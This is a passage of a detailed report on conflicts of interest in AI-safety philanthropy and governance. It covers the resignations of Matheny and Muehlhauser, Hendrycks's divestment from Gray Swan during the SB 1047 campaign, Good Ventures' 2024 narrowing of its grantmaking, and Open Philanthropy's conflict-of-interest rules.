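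Matheny's resignation ended his duties to Anthropic, but it came too late to affect the executive order, which Biden had signed while Matheny was still a trustee. RAND also kept its grants from Open Philanthropy. After Matheny left the trust, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described accusations inside RAND that he and other executives were pushing an effective altruist agenda.

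By 2026 critics had turned to Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, before the trust existed in its final form. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan later helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

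The payment arrangement was less suspicious than it sounds, because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work, but not for the Horizon fellows' work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Matheny could not have addressed the charge by leaving a trust he joined in 2023.

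### Cruz's letter

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He spent most of the letter accusing the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship. To show that RAND had close ties to companies that would benefit from the order, Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's trust. Matheny had left the trust nine months earlier. The trust also no longer had five members. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had resigned in April 2024 to join the government's new AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic had replaced neither man by the end of May.

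Part of the blame lies with Anthropic. Cruz cited its September 2023 announcement, which lists Matheny among the initial trustees and does not include a notice that he has left. Even Stein-Perlman, who followed the company's governance closely, at first assumed in 2024 that Matheny was still a trustee, and he wrote that he was disappointed not to have heard from Anthropic sooner. But Cruz's staff could have found the correct information, because VentureBeat had reported in January 2024 that Matheny was a trustee only until the end of 2023. The mistake persisted well after the letter, and in November 2025 an organisation chart in The Information (Pasricha, *Anthropic*) still placed Matheny at the trust.

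Cruz's second, larger mistake was calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's main donor owned part of Anthropic, and it had once made a grant to OpenAI, but neither company controlled it. The letter's main facts were still correct, since RAND had taken the money and worked on the order, and Matheny had been a trustee at the time.

Cruz wanted answers by 27 September. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists five requests, starting with a detailed account of RAND's role in the order. He also asked RAND to identify everyone whose work there had been funded by another organisation since January 2021, which would have included fellows like Horizon's. Neither RAND nor Cruz appears to have published a reply, so it is not clear whether RAND sent one. Cruz could not force RAND to reply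 because his party was in the minority. A public reply would at least have let RAND easily correct the record about the trust.

### Muehlhauser leaves the board

Muehlhauser's two jobs were harder to reconcile than Matheny's. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, so he had a large say in which policy experts it funded, and he was a director of a company that those experts' proposals would affect.

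Muehlhauser had disclosed in 2023 that the board seat was unpaid and came with no shares. This answers the suspicion that he would personally get rich, but a director without shares still has legal duties to the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against the stockholders' financial interests, though they may not disregard the company. A grant to a group that wanted very strict rules for Anthropic, or a pause in its work, would have put him in an awkward position even without shares.

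Muehlhauser stepped down in May 2024. Anthropic announced his departure on May 29, seven months after Politico's first article, in one sentence of *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. The company wrote that he had decided to leave "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy" and did not mention a conflict of interest or his lack of a financial stake. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have issued a statement about his finances at the time.

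By one account, Muehlhauser said more directly that the board seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. Both explanations could be true, since he could have left to concentrate on a job that the seat was making difficult. If the account is right, though, Anthropic left out the more informative reason, and an outsider who read only its announcement would not have known that anyone had dealt with a conflict of interest.

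Some of the sharpest objections came from people worried about AI risk, who thought Muehlhauser should have stayed. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's article guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted some distance from Anthropic, but thought that "just giving up a board seat seems like a bad call" and wanted a safety-focused successor. The loss may have been fairly small, because the trust was due to control a second seat that July and a third in November, and his seat was probably one of them.

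After leaving, he no longer had a duty to Anthropic while choosing Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees. But he still worked for an organisation whose main donor owned Anthropic shares, so his departure did not address the concern that those shares were influencing the grants.

### Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

Unlike Matheny and Muehlhauser, Hendrycks had a direct financial interest. In 2024 he was campaigning for SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped draft and promote the bill as a co-sponsor, along with the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action.

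Critics already disliked where the bill's support was coming from. Fortune (2024) reported on 15 July that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. It quoted Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who wrote "EA just doing EA things" after looking at a list of the bill's supporters. The next day Gray Swan, which Hendrycks had co-founded, announced its public launch. It sold tools for testing AI models and making them safer.

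Brandon Gorrell connected the two facts in an article for the online publication Pirate Wires. One copy, Gorrell (2024), *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, is dated 19 June 2024, and another, Pirate Wires (2024), is dated 19 July. The July date must be right, because Gorrell says Gray Swan launched that Tuesday and mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July.

The charge depends on what the bill's audits would have involved. SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to have safety and security protocols and to bring in outside auditors. Hendrycks compared these audits to those done by the accounting firm PwC. The auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its safety tests were good enough. Hendrycks also said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits and that he was not involved in any such work there.

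Gorrell, of Pirate Wires, was not satisfied. Gorrell argued that auditors need data to inspect, and that developers might use Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, to produce it. Gray Swan could then profit from the bill by selling to the companies under audit, even if it never audited anyone. Having a co-founder who had helped shape the law might also make the firm more attractive to customers and regulators. Gorrell also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

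This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but weak evidence that the profit would have been large. The bill covered only the biggest models, so few developers would have needed evidence for an audit, and the leading companies already tested their own systems. Gorrell gave no estimate of the extra sales. Pirate Wires also corrected its first version, which had claimed that a new state agency would designate the auditors. An official list of approved firms would have been far more valuable to a well-connected start-up than an open market.

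Gorrell also wrote that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, had described a smaller role on a podcast in May, saying it gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The difference hardly matters for the conflict of interest, because Hendrycks had publicly defended the bill and testified for it while owning part of the company.

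### The divestment and the $20 million

On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. It said it had no position on SB 1047, would not become a compliance auditor, and was not designing its products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements.

Gray Swan said Hendrycks was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", but he had an actual conflict, because he owned shares in a company that could plausibly have gained from a law he was promoting. Divestment was therefore the right remedy and went further than disclosure would have. Gray Swan did not say whether he was selling the shares, giving them away or returning them, and a sale would have cost him much less than a gift.

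The reported value of Hendrycks's Gray Swan stake, about $20 million, is wrong. It comes from Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account of the campaign, which first said he had given away roughly that much equity in an AI company. After readers questioned this, the author added a footnote saying the Gray Swan shares were worth far less. The $20 million figure was for equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

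Hendrycks began advising xAI in 2023, and TIME reported that he held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. He had arranged this before the dispute over Gray Swan, so it was not a concession to opponents of SB 1047. It also suggests he knew that owning shares in an AI company would look like a conflict of interest, so it is odd that he kept his stake in Gray Swan while campaigning for the bill.

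### After the shares were gone

Supporters treated Hendrycks's divestment as proof of his character. Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and blamed the charge on "trolls". It also argued that, by the critics' standard, Fei-Fei Li had a conflict of interest too. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had attacked the bill in a Fortune opinion piece that did not mention her own billion-dollar AI start-up or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

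Many opponents shifted their criticism from Hendrycks's shares to his donors, or had focused on the donors all along. Around August, a writer at From the New World claimed that the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors". Hendrycks could not address that criticism by divesting, because the Center for AI Safety still depended partly on Open Philanthropy funding.

Supporters' best reply was to point to the AI companies' own positions on SB 1047. On 15 August, The Nation (2024) noted that none of the major AI companies backed the bill, and that Google and Meta had opposed it unusually strongly. This is evidence against the theory that the bill was a scheme by the industry's leaders. It is weaker evidence against the charge about Moskovitz, because Anthropic, the company he had invested in, later came to favor the bill after lawmakers adopted some of its suggestions. Musk's xAI also supported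 the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. These facts make it hard to argue that Gray Swan caused the bill to fail or that the divestment nearly prevented the veto.

In November 2024 Hendrycks took another advisory job on similar terms, at Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models. He had no equity there either, and he said the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) retold the Gray Swan dispute and mentioned his divestment, so at least some readers who saw the accusation also learned that he had divested.

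### What each man gave up

| Person | Gave up | Interest removed | Ties that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | A seat on Anthropic's trust | A trustee's duty to Anthropic | RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Muehlhauser | A seat on Anthropic's board | A director's duty to Anthropic | An employer whose main donor owned Anthropic shares |
| Hendrycks | All his shares in Gray Swan | Profit from Gray Swan's growth | An advisory role there, and Open Philanthropy's funding of his nonprofit |

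Only Hendrycks is known to have given up something with a market price, although nobody has published the price. Muehlhauser lost no income from Anthropic and Matheny lost at most a trustee's compensation, so their resignations seem to have cost them little money.

They gave up influence over one of the most important AI companies, and other people shared the loss. Open Philanthropy lost a vote on Anthropic's board. After Matheny and Christiano had both left, the trust was without the two members Stein-Perlman regarded as its AI safety experts, and he worried that Anthropic would not replace them with similar people. Selling or surrendering shares does not have this side effect. When Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, the company kept his advice and the public lost nothing.

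Resigning ends the relationship with a company more completely than giving up shares does. Hendrycks could no longer profit from Gray Swan, but he still had reasons to want a company he had co-founded to do well, including friendship and his own reputation. Those incentives are probably weaker than that of a large shareholding, but an unpaid adviser can't easily get rid of them without leaving.

Matheny's conflict would have become more serious if he had stayed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, so the head of a government-funded think tank would have helped choose most of the company's directors. His departure did not rule out such double roles, though. Before the trust reached that majority, it appointed Richard Fontaine, who Anthropic said was chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington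 think tank that has advised on AI policy and received money from Open Philanthropy.

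## Good Ventures narrows its grantmaking, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser had left its board, Good Ventures said it would stop funding several small areas of work, citing a lack of time. Some of the people affected thought Moskovitz was really protecting his reputation, and he argued with them on a public forum.

### The announcement

Good Ventures wrote that the work it would stop funding made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas through Open Philanthropy, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. The announcement gave no dollar figures. Oliver Habryka, a former grantee and the most persistent critic of the decision, later estimated that Good Ventures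 gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, and 5 per cent of that is $30 million.

Good Ventures explained that it had added many areas over a couple of years while trying to give its money away faster. Each area took up its leaders' time and energy, which the foundation had not planned for. It now wanted fewer strategies, where its leaders "feel more bought in". It thus gave two separate reasons, a lack of time and a lack of conviction. It apologised to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

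Good Ventures added that it had made this decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. According to Habryka, the foundation had until then approved almost every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so an outsider could think that the staff really chose the grants. That was harder to believe after June 2024, because Moskovitz and Tuna had shown that they would overrule their advisers on which subjects to fund. There is no sign that the Anthropic stake played any part in the decision, but it weakens any defence that relies on the staff to keep the donors' interests from influencing grants.

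Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to grantees for the surprise and warned that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks such as AI. He thought more donors would make these fields less vulnerable to one donor's change of mind. They would also reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent on being such a dominant funder, which might make it less likely to leave. In the meantime, his staff would need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up the donors' attention, and Open Philanthropy would look for other donors sooner than it had planned.

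### Which areas lost support

Neither organisation published a full list at the time. The known areas come partly from the funders and partly from grantees.

| Area | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) | Funder: Berger | Good Ventures would not enter an area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore |
| Wild animal welfare | Grantee: Wild Animal Initiative | Good Ventures was making Open Philanthropy leave the field |
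| Welfare of shrimp, insects and other invertebrates | Grantees: Rethink Priorities and Shrimp Welfare Project | They were losing Open Philanthropy's support for this work |
| Rationalist community building | Grantee: Habryka | Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund it |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Grantee: Habryka; later, in a weaker form, funder: Muehlhauser | Good Ventures did not want to fund some or all of it |
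| Macrostrategy and futurism (research on humanity's long-term prospects) | Funder: Open Philanthropy, in 2025 | Good Ventures would now consider more of it, which implies an earlier limit |

Moskovitz's own comments support two of the grantees' reports. He said he was still unconvinced that insect welfare was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community.

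The cuts were small for Good Ventures but very large for some grantees. Open Philanthropy had provided 80 to 90 per cent of Shrimp Welfare Project's funding and about half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget. These charities had time to prepare, since Wild Animal Initiative's grant of $2 million a year ran until the end of June 2026. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, then made a non-binding commitment to support, until the end of 2026, the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had to drop.

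The rescue partly fulfilled Good Ventures' hope that other donors would step in, but for several charities it replaced one dominant funder with another. Wild Animal Initiative did not want to depend on the Navigation Fund either, and was considering cutting its budget by 40 per cent, from about $4 million a year to $2.4 million.

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the Lighthaven conference venue and LessWrong, the main website of the rationalists. The rationalists are a community that tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about AI. In his November 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer fund "rationality community building", even where most of the benefit went to AI safety researchers outside the community. He said most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought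 LessWrong was well worth funding.

Lightcone's budget had fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million, though the June decision was only one of the causes. Lightcone had also lost the support of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's other very large donor. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and exploratory projects.

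### The argument over reputation

Readers of Berger's post soon questioned the official reason. One asked why digital minds, a small field, should take up more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, which the donors were going to keep funding. This reader thought "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism.

Habryka offered two guesses. One was that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable, and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. The other was that they wanted to avoid things that would hurt their public reputation, "or are generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them.

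Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second "basically right" and added that the costs also fell on effective altruism's brand. As an example, he said digital minds research encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films. Readers took his agreement as an admission that the cuts were about public relations, and Moskovitz withdrew it, writing that everyone seemed to have misunderstood what he thought he was agreeing with.

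Moskovitz explained that he had read the part of Habryka's sentence after "or" as going beyond reputation, and had been glad to see someone say so. Habryka replied that he had never meant only public relations. They therefore disagreed less about the motive than the rest of the argument suggests, and the retraction doesn't mean that reputation was irrelevant. Moskovitz continued to describe it as one concern among several. He thought the term "PR risk" left out the demands on his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, all of which were more limited than his money.

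Moskovitz described other burdens, including his "anxiety about potential retribution" for the couple's national political work in an election year. He said this work already used up some of his tolerance for stress, and he would rather not use the rest on causes he only half believed in, such as insect welfare. He also felt responsible for where his money ended up, and was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He might have objected to such funding even if nobody had found out about it.

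Moskovitz used the often-quoted phrase "attack surface" when someone asked him to explain specific decisions. He refused because any further detail would give people more to attack, and he summed up the attitude in effective altruism as "give an inch, fight a mile". In a later comment, he said that he "actually meant attacks from EAs", who wanted to debate exactly where he had drawn the lines. Readers of Politico's investigation might otherwise assume he meant journalists.

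Moskovitz was also worried about journalists and local critics. Someone suggested that Good Ventures could give a lump sum to an independent grantmaker and disclaim responsibility for its choices. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him, correctly, that it was naive. He gave the example of a group that Good Ventures had funded in 2019 for unrelated work, which later supported Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of San Francisco. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed him for Boudin, and a public statement barely helped. Having another big donor around had not protected him either, because after FTX collapsed, outsiders counted him as a follower of Bankman-Fried.

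Habryka thought Moskovitz was wrong about how reputation works. He argued that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without demanding a justification, so a donor could fund good projects without defending each one. In his view, Moskovitz's retreat showed critics that pressure worked and would bring more of it. Habryka also expected the cuts to drive away supporters. He believed donors such as the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn had come to AI safety through the kind of strange ideas that Good Ventures was dropping. Moskovitz doubted that, and neither had much evidence beyond his own impressions of the donors.

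Moskovitz said he had first tried to remove problem grants one at a time, but could not tell in advance which would cause trouble. He no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff, and he could not get to know every grantee, so he ruled out broad categories and accepted that this would exclude some good work. Habryka called the result a blacklist. He argued that it ruled out a whole community and certain ways of working, even when Good Ventures still supported the goal, such as reducing the risk from AI. Moskovitz more or less agreed that the exclusions were broad, but thought they were necessary.

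The argument resumed in April 2025 with a podcast episode, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. Since then, he said, a project had needed to be *obviously* safe for the donors' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. By then Moskovitz had deleted his forum account, and his side of the 2024 exchange appeared there under anonymous labels.

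In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputation explanation an oversimplification. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had corrected particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, admitted to knowing little of the background but thought the main motive was moral, and that Moskovitz did not want to fund a community whose views on race he considered wrong. Moskovitz's remark about paying for other people's platforms fits a moral motive at least as well as a worry about bad press.

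### Right-of-centre AI policy and the chilling effect

Habryka's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with it. In his view, groups that depended on this money would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing all of it, so the largest funder in the field was giving AI policy groups a reason to become partisan.

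The head of one effective altruist organisation replied "This is false" and gave no evidence. Habryka then asked an OpenAI model to search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for right-leaning political groups in the United States, and reported that there seemed to be none. This is weak evidence, because when he asked about left-leaning groups, the model apparently counted some global health and animal charities, and Habryka conceded that the answer was not very good. Other commenters pointed to grants unrelated to AI, for the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and for a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union in 2021.

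Muehlhauser gave a better answer in late 2024. Writing in a personal capacity, he listed several misconceptions about what his team funded and said that it regularly recommended right-of-centre policy groups to donors. A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not mentioned Good Ventures among those donors. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was probably not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, and that they were very different from Habryka's "even slightly right of center".

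Muehlhauser didn't think the restriction mattered much in practice. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and that after years of searching his team had found few groups it considered good enough. He also pointed out that Good Ventures itself paid for plenty of work with Republicans, and gave Horizon's fellows as an example. Habryka replied that the other donors often turned down Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and that good candidates might have stayed away because of the funders' earlier choices.

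Habryka's original claim was too broad, but he was right that Good Ventures had a restriction. It came out in a reply to a pointed question, which did not help Open Philanthropy, because anyone thinking of starting a conservative AI policy group needed to know that the field's largest donor might refuse to fund it. The restriction also made it harder to present the funders as politically neutral, which mattered because Republicans such as Ted Cruz were already attacking the groups they funded.

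The dispute over conservative groups was part of a wider complaint about a chilling effect, in which people would avoid more than Good Ventures had ruled out. Nobody outside Good Ventures knew exactly what it would refuse to fund, and a grantee that guessed wrong could lose most of its budget. Habryka thought this would discourage researchers from pursuing arguments that led to awkward conclusions, and grantees from criticising the donors.

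Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced "a chilling effect", said he hadn't wanted this, and promised to try to reduce it. His concession is limited evidence of the effect, because he didn't work in Open Philanthropy's office and was relying on Habryka's account of how people there felt. Chilling effects are also hard to measure, since projects people are afraid to propose usually leave no record.

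Muehlhauser published a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised the leading AI companies. He corrected it after Habryka noticed that it included journalists from Vox's Future Perfect section, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. The rest of the list is useful evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's money buys silence about companies such as Anthropic, but it doesn't cover criticism of the donors, which was Habryka's point. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but thought Good Ventures was much less willing.

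One commenter, who had at first disliked the news, was more optimistic, arguing that projects do better with donors who wholeheartedly believe in them, so it was healthy for Good Ventures to leave work it had doubts about. The argument depends on such donors existing. Shrimp Welfare Project found one quickly, but Lightcone was still appealing to the public for money five months later.

### Was this a response to the conflict-of-interest charge?

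Good Ventures did not narrow its grantmaking mainly to answer Politico's conflict-of-interest charge. It kept its AI policy grants, which it would have cut first if that had been the aim. Coefficient Giving later ran a call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, and named Good Ventures as a possible funder of the strongest ones.

The areas Good Ventures cut had little to do with the accusation. They included work on shrimp and wild animals, in which an Anthropic shareholder has no financial stake. Digital minds is a possible exception, because research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern could affect how Anthropic is allowed to treat its models. A shareholder who funded that research would have a conflict of interest. But Moskovitz gave other reasons for not funding it, and said he would be happy to see someone else do so.

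Most of these areas had attracted little bad press. One forum user observed that nearly all the hostile coverage of the past year concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, especially on AI risk. The user's one possible exception was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists had bought as a conference venue with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue, and said he came "from the 'less is less' school of PR", meaning he hoped that funding fewer controversial things would attract less controversy overall.

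That remark is the best evidence that outside criticism had some influence. Moskovitz expected to keep defending his work on AI risk and wanted fewer other positions to defend at the same time. His worry about *Terminator* also supports this, since he feared that research on digital minds would make his main cause look silly. Even after withdrawing the comment, he said that a different funder could reduce the problem. In September 2026, Berger told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the effective altruism label had "taken a lot of reputational hits".

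The timing doesn't show whether Politico's October 2023 investigation led to the narrowing, at least some of which was probably under way before then. Habryka's estimate of when Moskovitz's attitude changed includes that month but also several months before it. Habryka also dated Lightcone's last funding request to about April 2023, and said that Open Philanthropy had been unenthusiastic about everything except LessWrong.

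Whatever the motive, the cuts did not reduce the conflict of interest, because Moskovitz still had his Anthropic shares and Good Ventures was still paying for advice on AI policy. The cuts may have made the ideological problem slightly worse, because the field's largest funder was now supporting a narrower range of views about AI. Berger's search for other donors was a more promising response to that problem.

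### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy updated Berger's post to say that Good Ventures was now willing to fund work on digital minds if Open Philanthropy recommended it. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" and in a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a very big change, because it was by then working with more donors and could often find money for projects that did not suit Good Ventures.

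The update did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist community, and it gave no reason for the change. The areas that came back were the ones closest to AI, so Moskovitz may have come to see them as part of the cause he most wanted to spend his time on. Politics may also have played a part. Republicans had controlled the White House and both houses of Congress since January, so a funder that wanted to influence AI policy had reason to support groups that Republicans would listen to.

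Other funders had meanwhile begun funding work on digital minds. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a consortium run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, offering fellowships and project grants for work on whether AI systems could be conscious. The field's annual review, *Digital Minds in 2025*, noted that Good Ventures appeared open to the subject again. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited another round of applications, which closed in July 2026. Good Ventures' absence had therefore led to a source of funding that did not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, as the foundation had said it hoped.

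Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, continued to adjust its own programmes in 2026. In February it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools to improve forecasting, stating that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. In July it put Caleb Watney in charge of its work on US AI policy and government relations, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that he had co-founded and that Open Philanthropy had supported early on. His background may help with Republicans who distrust effective altruism, but Good Ventures still decides which conservative groups it will fund.

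## Disclosure and payment rules at Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI and METR

Open Philanthropy's written rules on conflicts of interest covered its staff, not its donors. Epoch AI and METR, two nonprofits that measure what AI models can do, had a more direct problem because they test the products of companies that have given them money or free services. Epoch changed its disclosure rules in 2025 after a dispute over money from OpenAI, and METR stopped taking donations from employees of leading AI companies.

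### Open Philanthropy's rules for its staff

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. Under the policy, a conflict can come from a single event, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend a conference, or from a lasting relationship, such as a staff member's marriage to an executive at a grantee.

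Open Philanthropy places the strictest duties on grant investigators, the staff who examine possible grants. Each investigator must keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. Open Philanthropy's lawyers then consult its leaders and decide which conflicts need action, from a warning to the other approvers up to full recusal. The choice depends on how strong the tie is, how biased or unfair the decision might look, and whether anyone else could reasonably do the review.

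Staff also need approval before accepting outside pay, and must declare any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The summary includes no general ban on owning shares in AI companies.

Most of this disclosure is internal, to managers, approvers and lawyers. Open Philanthropy does not promise to publish the lists or say who was recused from which grant, though it has sometimes volunteered such details, as on the page for its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Otherwise, outsiders can read the rules but cannot check whether anyone followed them.

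The policy also covers only "team members", and none of its examples involves a donor. The organisation made no obvious change to this when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The introduction to its *Conflict of Interest Policy* is the same except for the name.

### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, had conflicts of interest that were much harder to handle than those of an investigator with a friend at a think tank. The ties to the Amodei family that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 concerned OpenAI. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to start Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. His closest tie to the industry, his relationship with Daniela Amodei, was now to Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested.

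Karnofsky's marriage fits the policy's general definition, though it doesn't quite match the example of a spouse at a grantee, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic rather than giving it a grant. Karnofsky's family stood to gain if Anthropic did well, and Open Philanthropy paid for advice on how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic.

Recusal could have solved part of this problem, since Karnofsky could have let a colleague decide on a grant to a group that tested Anthropic's models. But the policy relies on finding a reasonable alternative reviewer, and when the conflicted person runs the organisation, the alternatives are people who work for him. Karnofsky would still have influenced which subjects the AI programme covered and whom it hired. Almost any large decision about AI policy could affect Anthropic, so complete recusal would have meant giving up AI work. The problem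 shrank after Alexander Berger took over as chief executive in 2023.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, although he was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had co-founded the field's largest funder. The news came out in February, when Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he had updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he reported to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

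*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online critique from June 2026, found no evidence that Karnofsky had influenced grants from inside Anthropic, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent it. That claim is a little too strong, because grant investigators have to list their close friends and mentors. Any investigator Karnofsky had mentored should therefore have declared it before assessing a group that evaluates Anthropic. The critique is right that the public cannot see whether they did.

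### Later moves and the argument about equity

Other staff followed. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that examined its main assumptions about AI. He left in autumn 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote at the time that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, but that he thought the company did more good than harm.

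Carlsmith also decided to accept Anthropic shares, at least for now. One reader objected that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. He agreed that the conflict was real. He said he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security and family, and that he might give up the shares later if his role changed.

An Anthropic employee who held shares said that the value of the shares hardly affected decisions at work. The employee thought that friendships and a secure, high-status job were much stronger sources of bias. Someone else replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

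Another participant suggested that owning shares could make a warning more credible, because a shareholder who calls for caution is arguing against his own financial interest. That seems right among colleagues who know what caution would cost the company. But another commenter pointed out that this argument works badly in public, because many people already believe that warnings about AI are good for business.

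Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove their shares without cutting their income. Asking them to turn down shares and accept lower pay would be cheaper for the company, but Carlsmith worried that it would push good researchers towards jobs that make models more powerful.

Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules do little about staff who move to companies its grants affect, since the rules stop applying once someone leaves. The time before they leave is more awkward, because a grant investigator may be hoping for a job at one of those companies. The policy names former employers but not prospective ones, though its catch-all wording about "any other interests" could cover job talks. The public summary doesn't include a waiting period between leaving Open Philanthropy and starting such a job.

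### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

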